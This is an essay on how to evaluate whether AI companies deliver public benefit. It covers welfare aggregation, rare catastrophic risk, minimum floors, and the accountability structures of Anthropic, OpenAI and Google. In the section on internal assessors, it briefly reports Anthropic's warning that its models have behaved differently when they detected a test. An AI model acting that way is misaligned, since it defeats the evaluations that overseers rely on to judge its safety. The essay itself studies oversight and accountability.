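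Reporting figures separately can reveal patterns that an average would hide. In December 2026, UNDP introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) gives an average score on this index of 0.62 for countries with low human development and 0.61 for those with very high human development. Rich, well-educated countries thus score no better on nature than poor ones. Merging this index with the Human Development Index would have hidden that result behind the rich countries' lead in income and schooling.

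A dashboard settles a decision only when one option is at least as good as the others on every indicator. Otherwise someone still has to weigh the gains and losses, perhaps without saying how. A company can also advertise the indicators that improved and ignore the rest. Presentation also gives some indicators more weight. The Office for National Statistics updates seven headline measures every quarter and the full set once a year, so the other 52 will probably get less attention.

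Ruan proposes a compromise in a 2026 theory of value for an economy after AGI. The main result of an evaluation is a profile showing what got better or worse for each affected group, compared with a credible alternative. The evaluator may add a single score to help with a particular decision, but only after disclosing the weights, the period and whose interests come first, and the score cannot override a minimum standard.

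Ruan gives the example of two firms that install identical AI agents, halve the working hours needed for each unit of output and raise their profits. One lays people off quickly and monitors those who remain. The other shares the profits, shortens the working week and lets staff help redesign their jobs. Financial measures would rank the firms about equally, while the profile would show the difference. Ruan leaves the weights and floor levels to later work and public debate, so an evaluator can use the theory to decide what to disclose but not yet to reach a verdict.

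### Gains for some people and losses for others

Suppose an AI system makes 900 people better off by 2 units of wellbeing each and 100 people worse off by 10.

900 × 2 − 100 × 10 = +800

If losses count double, the answer changes:

900 × 2 − 2 × 100 × 10 = −200

The verdict changes from favorable to unfavorable when a loss counts more than 1.8 times as much as a gain. We cannot determine from the system's effects whether the right weight is above or below 1.8.

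A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, counting each unit equally, and judges the system a success because the total is +800. This method gives everyone's interests equal weight, but it lets many small gains outweigh a few people's ruin.

Prioritarianism gives more weight to gains and losses for people who are worse off. Unlike counting losses double, it makes the verdict depend on where people start. One way to apply it is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing. If everyone starts at 50, the total rises by about 51 and the system still passes. If the 100 losers instead start at 12 and fall to 2, the total falls by about 79 and the system fails.

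Someone who thinks in terms of rights asks how the losses happened. If the 100 people lost customers to a better product, the system may have violated nobody's rights. If it wrongly accused them of fraud, a gain for 900 other people would not justify that. Rights can be hard to apply when a system slightly raises everyone's risk, since almost any useful technology does that.

The winners could also compensate the losers. If payments could transfer wellbeing without waste, each of the 900 winners could give up 1.2 units, which would more than cover the losses and still leave every winner ahead. This would satisfy most critics, but only if the payments were made, and a positive total shows at most that they were possible.

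An average can hide a lot of inequality. UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI lowers a country's scores for health, education and income according to how unequally each is distributed. Nepal's overall score drops from 0.622 to 0.437, with the largest reduction in education. UNDP acknowledges that the index can't show whether the same people come last in all three, because the data come from different surveys. An AI evaluation can avoid this weakness by measuring several outcomes for the same people. Separate averages would not reveal, for example, whether the translators who lose their income also lose their health.

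### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes say that mathematics has shown collective welfare to be a meaningless idea. They usually have in mind a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the whole group. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
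- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two options.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting breaks the first condition. Suppose a third of the town ranks three plans A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the majority has no consistent order.

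The theorem therefore rules out a perfect way to combine rankings, but a town can still choose a plan by a fair, if imperfect, vote. Majority voting works well in some common situations, such as when the plans differ only in size and everyone prefers plans closer to their favourite size.

Amartya Sen replied that Arrow's framework leaves out most of what we know about people's lives. From rankings alone, we can learn that 900 people prefer the AI system and 100 oppose it, but not whether each opponent loses 10 units or a hundredth of a unit. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen showed that fair rules become possible again if we can compare one person's gains with another's losses. These comparisons can be rough, because we don't need an exact scale to know that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost.

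Sen's argument reopens the question but doesn't settle which rule to choose. Once welfare is comparable, both the utilitarian total and the prioritarian one are possible, and they can give different verdicts on the same AI system. Both also depend on the accuracy of the comparisons, which often rest on survey answers, and people in different circumstances may mean different things by the same answer.

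### Disasters that have not happened yet

Every method so far uses observed outcomes. An AI system that helps run an electricity grid might bring a benefit of 1 unit a year but have a 0.1% chance each year of failing and causing a loss of 5,000 units.

expected value per year = 1 − 0.001 × 5,000 = −4

chance of ten years without a disaster = 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

On average, the system does far more harm than good. Yet after ten years an honest evaluator would almost certainly report ten benefits and no losses. Better indicators wouldn't help, because the harm would not have occurred during those ten years.

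A clean record should hardly change anyone's mind about a risk this small. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that the system is perfectly safe or that it has the 0.1% annual risk of disaster. After ten years without a disaster, the evaluator should lower the probability that the system has this risk only from 50% to about 49.75%.

The system's expected gains equal its expected losses if the yearly risk of disaster is 1 in 5,000. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is lower than that, an evaluator would need about 15,000 years without a disaster. Running the system on 1,500 grids for ten years would provide as much evidence, but only if failures on different grids were independent. If every grid used the same AI model, one flaw could make them all fail on the same day.

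Common summary statistics can miss the danger too. In 99.9% of years the outcome is +1, so an evaluator who asks how bad things get in a 1-in-100 year will get the answer "+1". Ruan suggests a separate account of the downside, which might use a measure called conditional value at risk. This is the average outcome across the worst cases, here the worst 1% of years:

(0.1 × −4,999 + 0.9 × 1) ÷ 1 ≈ −499

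The danger is visible in this figure, but calculating it requires an estimate of the 0.1%. Engineers can study near misses, attack the system in tests, or work out which parts would have to fail together, but each method can miss kinds of failure that nobody has imagined. Experts can also give estimates, which may differ enormously. If nine experts put the yearly risk at 0.001% and a tenth puts it at 1%, the average is about 0.1%, and the system looks harmful. Without the tenth expert, it looks safe and worthwhile. The average depends almost entirely on that expert, who may have noticed a real problem that the others missed or may be wrong.

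An evaluator should therefore publish the range of risk estimates and the break-even risk next to the record of benefits, rather than combine them into one number. In this case, the report would list a benefit of 1 unit a year so far, a break-even risk of 0.02%, and expert risk estimates from 0.001% to 1%. Readers could then see that the verdict depends on the risk and that experts disagree about it.

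Developers can fairly object that anyone could condemn any product by inventing a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe. People who claim a risk should have to describe how the disaster would happen and what evidence would lower their estimate. The same standard should apply to rare benefits. A ten-year record also provides little evidence about a 0.1% yearly chance that an AI system discovers a cure for a major disease, so a company may count that chance if its estimate meets the standard.

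### Floors

An evaluator can rule out some harms instead of trying to price them all. The economist Kate Raworth pictures the limits as a doughnut. The inner edge is a social foundation of minimum standards, such as those for food, housing and political voice. The outer edge is an ecological ceiling based on the planetary boundaries. An economy should stay between the two, so extra income cannot make up for hunger or a ruined climate.

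A floor of 0.4 on every score would reject the profile (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) and accept (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). It would also accept (0.41, 0.41, 0.41) and reject (0.9, 0.9, 0.39), which seems unreasonable. Any exact threshold is partly arbitrary. Defenders can reply that speed limits are arbitrary too, and that a limit everyone knows in advance is harder to manipulate than a judgement made afterwards. This reply is stronger where harm rises steeply near the threshold, as when a river becomes too warm for trout to survive.

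Floors can also block very large gains. Suppose an AI laboratory could develop a drug that saves 100,000 lives, but its data centre would push a river 0.1°C over the limit for one week. A strict floor would rule out the project, which few people would agree with. Ruan lists softer versions, including steep penalties for falling below the floor. If each unit of shortfall counted as ten, the drug would probably go ahead while a slightly faster chatbot would not. But a penalty is another rate of exchange, so the council would again have to defend a number.

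Many people and ecosystems are already below any reasonable floor, so a rule against making a shortfall worse is more workable than one that rejects every project until nobody is hungry, which would block projects that reduce hunger. The council could refuse any expansion that warms the river further or adds to the noise at the farm workers' camp, then use an index or its own judgement to choose among the remaining plans.

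Almost every project has some chance of pushing someone below a floor, so a rule that banned any such chance would forbid nearly everything. The rule needs a maximum probability, such as 0.02% a year for the AI system on the electricity grid. Estimates of the risk range from 0.001% to 1%, so the rule also has to specify in advance whose estimate will count.

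## Who checks the claims and what follows from failure

A limit on risk does little good if the company that might exceed it also estimates the risk and decides what happens next. Accountability consists of a duty to report, a judge other than the reporter, and a consequence if the result is bad. For the invented triage tool, the developer reports which clinics use it, the health authority counts deaths in the official register, and the authority stops paying if the tool misses its threshold. If the authority had promised to pay regardless, the developer could report the same failure every year and still be paid.

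### The law for public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance profit, the stated public benefit and the interests of those affected.

The law sets no weights for this balance. Under § 365, directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid decisions that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is loose enough that one board could give profit nine-tenths of the weight and another one-tenth, and a sensible person might approve of either. Directors also owe no duty under this law to the people who should benefit. The data centre's neighbours could still sue over the noise, but not over how little weight the board gave their interests.

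Section 366 requires the company to send its stockholders a statement with four elements at least every two years. These elements resemble the parts of a testable claim, but the company still has a lot of freedom.

| The statement must include | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|
| The board's objectives for the public benefit | Whether they have a number or a date |
| The standards for measuring progress | Which indicators to use, and whether to choose them before the results are in |
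| Objective facts based on those standards | Whether to compare them with what would have happened otherwise |
| An assessment of the company's success | Who makes it |

The company doesn't have to publish the statement, use an outside standard or obtain outside certification, unless its own certificate or bylaws say so.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and § 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion. Two per cent of that would be $20 billion, so the $2 million minimum would apply. If the data centre belonged to Anthropic, the town's 10,000 residents could reach that minimum by buying $200 of shares each. They would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible person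 would have approved of the board's decision.

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of public benefit corporations must balance that wealth with other people's interests (quoted in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*).

This could matter most when someone offers to buy the company. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the site. A public benefit corporation's board could have considered that concern, but the law would not have specified how much weight to give it or required anyone to measure afterwards whether the sale had harmed the public.

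### Anthropic's five pillars

Anthropic has published a Public Benefit Report and plans to publish one every year, though Delaware requires neither. In the foreword, co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" and doesn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. The report defines success through five "pillars", and Anthropic's website summarises the end state for each in a sentence.

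| Pillar | What success means | What would make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | A maximum yearly risk, and someone independent to estimate it |
| Safety is a universal practice backed by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which regulators enforce | A list of practices, and inspections to see who follows them |
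| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | Separate measures of public services and of peace |
| AI expands prosperity and flourishing | Unprecedented growth empowers every person to pursue a good life | A growth rate, and a measure of what people are able to do |
| Everyone shares the benefits | Transformative benefits reach people everywhere | A minimum gain for the groups that gain least |

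These summaries give no amounts, starting points or dates, which is forgivable in a single sentence, and the report could supply them in the two or three pages it has on each pillar. Some pillars would still be hard to test as worded, since "every person" and "everywhere" raise the same problem as "all of humanity". The pillar on safety practices mainly describes the activities of developers and regulators, and those practices could be followed in full while accidents continued. Growth and shared benefits are outcomes, but Anthropic would have to show how much of them it had caused.

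The evidence in the foreword is easier to assess, and nearly all of it is output:

- Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many medicines do. The step usually takes a specialist weeks or months, but no patient benefits until a drug works.
- The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from as much as a day. An outcome would be fewer infections because help arrived sooner.
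- Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Someone has to fix a flaw before it protects anyone, and an outcome would be fewer successful attacks.

The most promising numbers come from Burkina Faso, where a team from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. According to Anthropic, the clinics had seen over 6,000 women during pregnancy, but health workers had attended the deliveries of only 1,762, or at most 29%. Some of the others may not have given birth yet or may have given birth elsewhere, and the team is investigating.

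The 29% measures something that matters to the women, but not a change that Claude brought about. The team could use it as the baseline for a testable claim by predicting that the share will reach 40% within a year at clinics with dashboards, and comparing those clinics with similar ones that still use paper. If the share rose equally at both, the dashboards would probably not be the reason.

Anthropic has also invited the public to send in their hardest questions about AI. In the invitation, it promises to track and publicly report the specific actions it takes in response. This is a real commitment to report, but it is self-imposed and again covers Anthropic's actions rather than their outcomes.

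### Goals with dates

Anthropic already publishes another kind of goal in a more testable form. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is an archive of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One entry concerns the company's own ability to find weaknesses in its safeguards. Leaving the technical content aside, the entry has most of the parts of a testable claim:

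| Part | The safety goal |
|---|---|
| Date set | 19 February 2026 |
| Comparison | Outsiders whom Anthropic pays to find weaknesses |
| Threshold | Match or exceed what all of them find together |
| Target date | 1 January 2027 |
| Confidence | Moderate |
| Result | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Assessor | Anthropic |

The company can therefore write goals this way. The equivalent for the fourth or fifth pillar would name a group of people, a change in their lives and a year. It would be harder to write, because Anthropic has far more control over its own security tests than over anyone's income. Amodei's foreword makes the same distinction between outcomes the company directly controls and those for which it depends on partners. But dependence on partners is a reason to set a modest threshold rather than none, since aid organisations set targets even though they rely on roads and nurses.

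Publishing every change to a company's standards is useful too, although it doesn't stop the company from lowering them. Anthropic lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, with the date each took effect and a marked-up copy of the changes. It put three new versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

One of the complaints a critic lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the third major version of Anthropic's policy dropped promises to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Marked-up copies of the policy let outsiders see exactly what changed and argue about it. But if a company may replace a promise whenever keeping it becomes difficult, the only consequence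 is disclosure of the change.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised. Its original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that set out the conditions under which he would not object to the reorganisation.

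A year later, a group of critics published *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which grades the company on those conditions. The group had told Bonta in May that the board structure lacked adequate safeguards, so it was not neutral, but some of its findings are easy to check. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to add a director who did not also sit on the business's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of its 11 directors still sit on both boards, so most of the people who should put the mission first also have a duty to investors. The critics conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent.

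This condition has a number, a deadline and someone outside the company who judges compliance and can take the company to court. That makes it more enforceable than anything in a mission statement, but it only covers who sits on the board. A board with 11 independent directors could still fail to benefit anyone, and one full of investors might do a lot of good. Independence makes an honest judgement of benefit more likely, but the benefit still has to be measured.

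The report card also notes that Sam Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. These stakes could matter under Delaware law because the lenient test in § 365 protects only directors without a conflict of interest.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Delaware therefore requires it to give its stockholders a first statement by about October 2027, but the public has no right to see it.

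The OpenAI Foundation's figures mostly describe money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides its holdings at the end of 2025 into $140.2 billion of shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more. The Foundation gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations, an average of roughly $200,000 each. That was more than five times the grants on its 2024 tax return but only 0.025% of its holdings. A charity can't spend shares in a private company as easily as cash, and the restructuring was only two months old at the end of the year, so the low rate is not yet a failure. But grant spending is an input, so even a much higher rate wouldn't show whether the grants helped anyone.

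The OpenAI Foundation's home page describes three programmes, on curing diseases, resilience to AI's risks, and civil society, but gives no target or result for any of them. One recent project, which offers AI forecasts to farmers with small plots, would suit a proper test because the Foundation could offer the forecasts to some villages a season earlier than others and compare the harvests.

### Google, an ordinary company

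Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. It has no legal duty to balance profit against Google DeepMind's promise to benefit humanity, or to report whether it has kept that promise. Its founders made a similar promise before. Ortutay recalls that Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but the motto was not legally binding, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

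Ortutay notes that Google regularly reports on its efforts to develop AI responsibly, but efforts are activities, not outcomes. Google has accepted more outside checking of its environmental figures than § 366 requires of a public benefit corporation. Ernst & Young's review covered Alphabet's own emissions but not the benefit it claims, which is the emissions it says its products helped others avoid.

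Whether a company is an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation does not determine how well it reports. The legal form mainly affects what directors may do when the public's interests conflict with the stockholders'.

### Who can overrule the managers

Anthropic's main answer to doubts about its mission is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can elect and remove directors, which is a stronger sanction than publishing a critical report.

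According to Anthropic's share filing, the directors whom the trust elects will make up a majority of the board. Ortutay explains why the majority is less secure than it sounds:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other stockholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent |

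The trust can fill three of the seven board seats by itself, but it needs the founders' cooperation to fill the fourth, which could decide a tied vote. Gadinis also points out that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. They are not fully separate from the company, because existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Even so, few companies have any directors who don't depend on investors for their seats, and these three can ask awkward questions.

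The record of such guardians is short and discouraging. Only three for-profit companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, have ever let guardians of a mission override investors, according to Fortune's (2026) report on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the company's social mission. In 2022, Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business over the board's objections, and the board sued Unilever. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

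*Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and from employees whom OpenAI could not replace. They did not need votes, because Microsoft could threaten to withdraw computing power and the employees could threaten to leave. The paper asks whether AI companies have been solving the wrong problem by weakening shareholders. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the slow loss of a company's social mission to market pressure "amoral drift".

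Three cases are too few to estimate how often guardians fail, but they suggest testing Anthropic's trust by asking whether the company could carry on if the trustees made a decision that its staff and suppliers hated. This test has nothing to do with the trust's legal powers.

### Whether the structures change anything

Lévesque (2026) compares the three companies' legal structures in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute. Google is an ordinary corporation, OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit through a "capped-profit" hybrid to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with its trust. Lévesque argues that all three end up following the market and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. AI is so expensive that each needs investors' money. Anthropic lost $1.26 billion on its operations in the first nine months of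 2026, despite revenue of $33.2 billion.

Read strictly, a claim about *any* tension fails if a company gave up significant profit for the public even once. Dario Amodei offers several candidates from the past year, including support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, strict filters against biological weapons, a delayed release of the model Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that these came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

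Gadinis also cautions that restraint may win Anthropic customers, because it sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want a supplier they can trust. A chatbot company funded by advertising, by contrast, loses money when it restrains its product. Some of Anthropic's sacrifices could therefore be good long-term business. That doesn't make them less valuable to the public, but they can't show what the company would do if restraint were never profitable. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly, for example if Chinese models with fewer restrictions started to win customers.

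Amodei and the critics also argue from lists they chose themselves. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, listed nine items, including heavy spending on faster AI research and a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled some of them better and regards others as ordinary business. A fairer test would first choose a set of decisions, such as every major release in a given year, and then have someone independent record which ones the company delayed, for how long and at what cost.

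Nearly all the examples on both sides concern safety. They help show whether Anthropic takes precautions, but someone could accept every item on Amodei's list and still not know whether anyone's life had improved.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

Gadinis divides self-regulation into making rules, applying them and monitoring the results, and considers monitoring Anthropic's weak point. Companies tend to hide failures, and in scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to Enron and FTX, insiders knew long before the public did. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis adds that the company is working to develop an evaluator.

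Anthropic has already let METR, an outside evaluator, see internal records to assess the company's pace of research, although it redacted much of the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports but affirmed that the risk was low. OpenAI has asked California for stronger rules that include independent audits, but the *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company's own reforms remain voluntary.

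These assessors study danger and the pace of research. Their work matters for an overall verdict because a small risk of disaster can outweigh years of benefits. But they would be poorly placed to judge the benefits, which occur in clinics, schools and homes. Measuring those benefits requires access to death registers and exam results more than to a laboratory's computers.

A company can put pressure on an assessor by withholding money or access. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records.

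An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are paid. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The team reported in a 2013 paper that auditors under the old system often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

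The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure than human wellbeing. Still, AI companies could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a common fund, which an independent body would use to pay assessors it chose. The assessors would need a contract that covers benefit as well as safety, and the right to publish what they find.

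### Paying for results

An honest audit matters more when money depends on the result. Under a social impact bond, private investors pay for a public programme and the government repays them only if it works. The first one, launched in Britain in 2010, funded support for men leaving Peterborough prison after short sentences. The government would pay in full if reconvictions were at least 7.5% lower than among similar prisoners elsewhere. They were 9% lower, and the investors got their money back with a return of about 3% a year.

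A similar scheme in New York paid for therapy for teenagers at the Rikers Island jail. Independent evaluators found that it did not reduce the number who returned to jail. The programme ended in 2015 and the city paid nothing, whereas the public usually pays for an ordinary grant even when the project fails. The bank Goldman Sachs had lent $7.2 million, but a charity founded by Michael Bloomberg had guaranteed $6 million of it, so the charity bore most of the loss.

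Payment for results also requires that the tool's effect on the outcome can be distinguished from chance. Suppose the health authority pays the triage developer for each year in which the 40 clinics with the tool have at least nine fewer deaths than the 40 comparison clinics. Each group would have about 300 deaths without the tool, and the gap between them varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(300 + 300), or 24. The developer would be paid in more than a third of years for a useless tool and in only about half for a tool that saves nine lives a year, so it would have a weak incentive to improve the software. Counting the dangerously ill patients who reach hospital in time would again work better, provided that the authority decides who was dangerously ill.

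Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. At a company value of $1 trillion, those shares would be worth $50 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose that form over a charity so that it could give in different ways.

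This would be an enormous gift, and it lets the public share in the company's success. But the trigger is the share price, so the fund would grow as long as investors were happy, even if AI were making people worse off. Anthropic could instead tie a further 2% to an outcome. In its own survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. The company could register a target for one disease and promise to give shares to an independent charity if it missed. Unlike any of the present arrangements, this would cost stockholders something if the public benefit failed to arrive.

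### Managers' pay

Boards could also tie executives' bonuses to a measure of public benefit. This puts pressure on the people who make decisions, but it also gives them a reason to manipulate the measure.

In 2014, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs investigated the department's hospitals in Phoenix, where waiting times counted towards managers' bonuses and pay rises. Official figures showed that a sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 24 days for a first appointment, but the inspectors found that the average was 115 days. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for care without appearing on the official list.

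AI companies should therefore tie executives' bonuses only to figures that someone else collects. A bonus for fewer deaths in a public register is fairly safe. A bonus for a wellbeing score that the company calculates from its own users' answers would risk repeating the problems of Phoenix, because even honest managers could find a reason to prefer the more flattering method.

### Regulators and unsupported claims

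Governments already punish companies that promise benefits without evidence. In 2016, the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company had advertised that the games would help people at work and school and delay mental decline in old age, but the FTC said the company lacked the science to support this. In 2024, DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot it called a robot lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC said the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer.

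Both companies had made claims specific enough to be proven false. A promise to "benefit all of humanity" is much safer for a company to make because no regulator could disprove it. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, but its investigation concerns safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, not whether their products deliver the promised benefits.

This gives companies an incentive to keep their promises vague. If Anthropic predicted that its dashboards would bring health workers to 40% of births and the figure turned out to be 35%, critics and perhaps lawyers could cite the missed target. They would have no such evidence against a rival that promised only to transform healthcare. Heavier penalties for missed targets could strengthen this incentive, because companies would set easy targets or none.

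Delaware could reduce the problem by punishing vagueness instead. It could require every public benefit corporation to publish its § 366 statement, with at least one numerical target, a deadline and an outside assessor. A company would then break the law if it failed to state a target or misreported the result, but not if it missed the target and reported that honestly. Companies might still choose trivial targets, but the public would be able to see them.

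Customers can decide what an honest failure costs. For example, a health authority buying a triage tool can sign a contract that specifies the indicator, the threshold and its right to stop paying, without waiting for Delaware to act.
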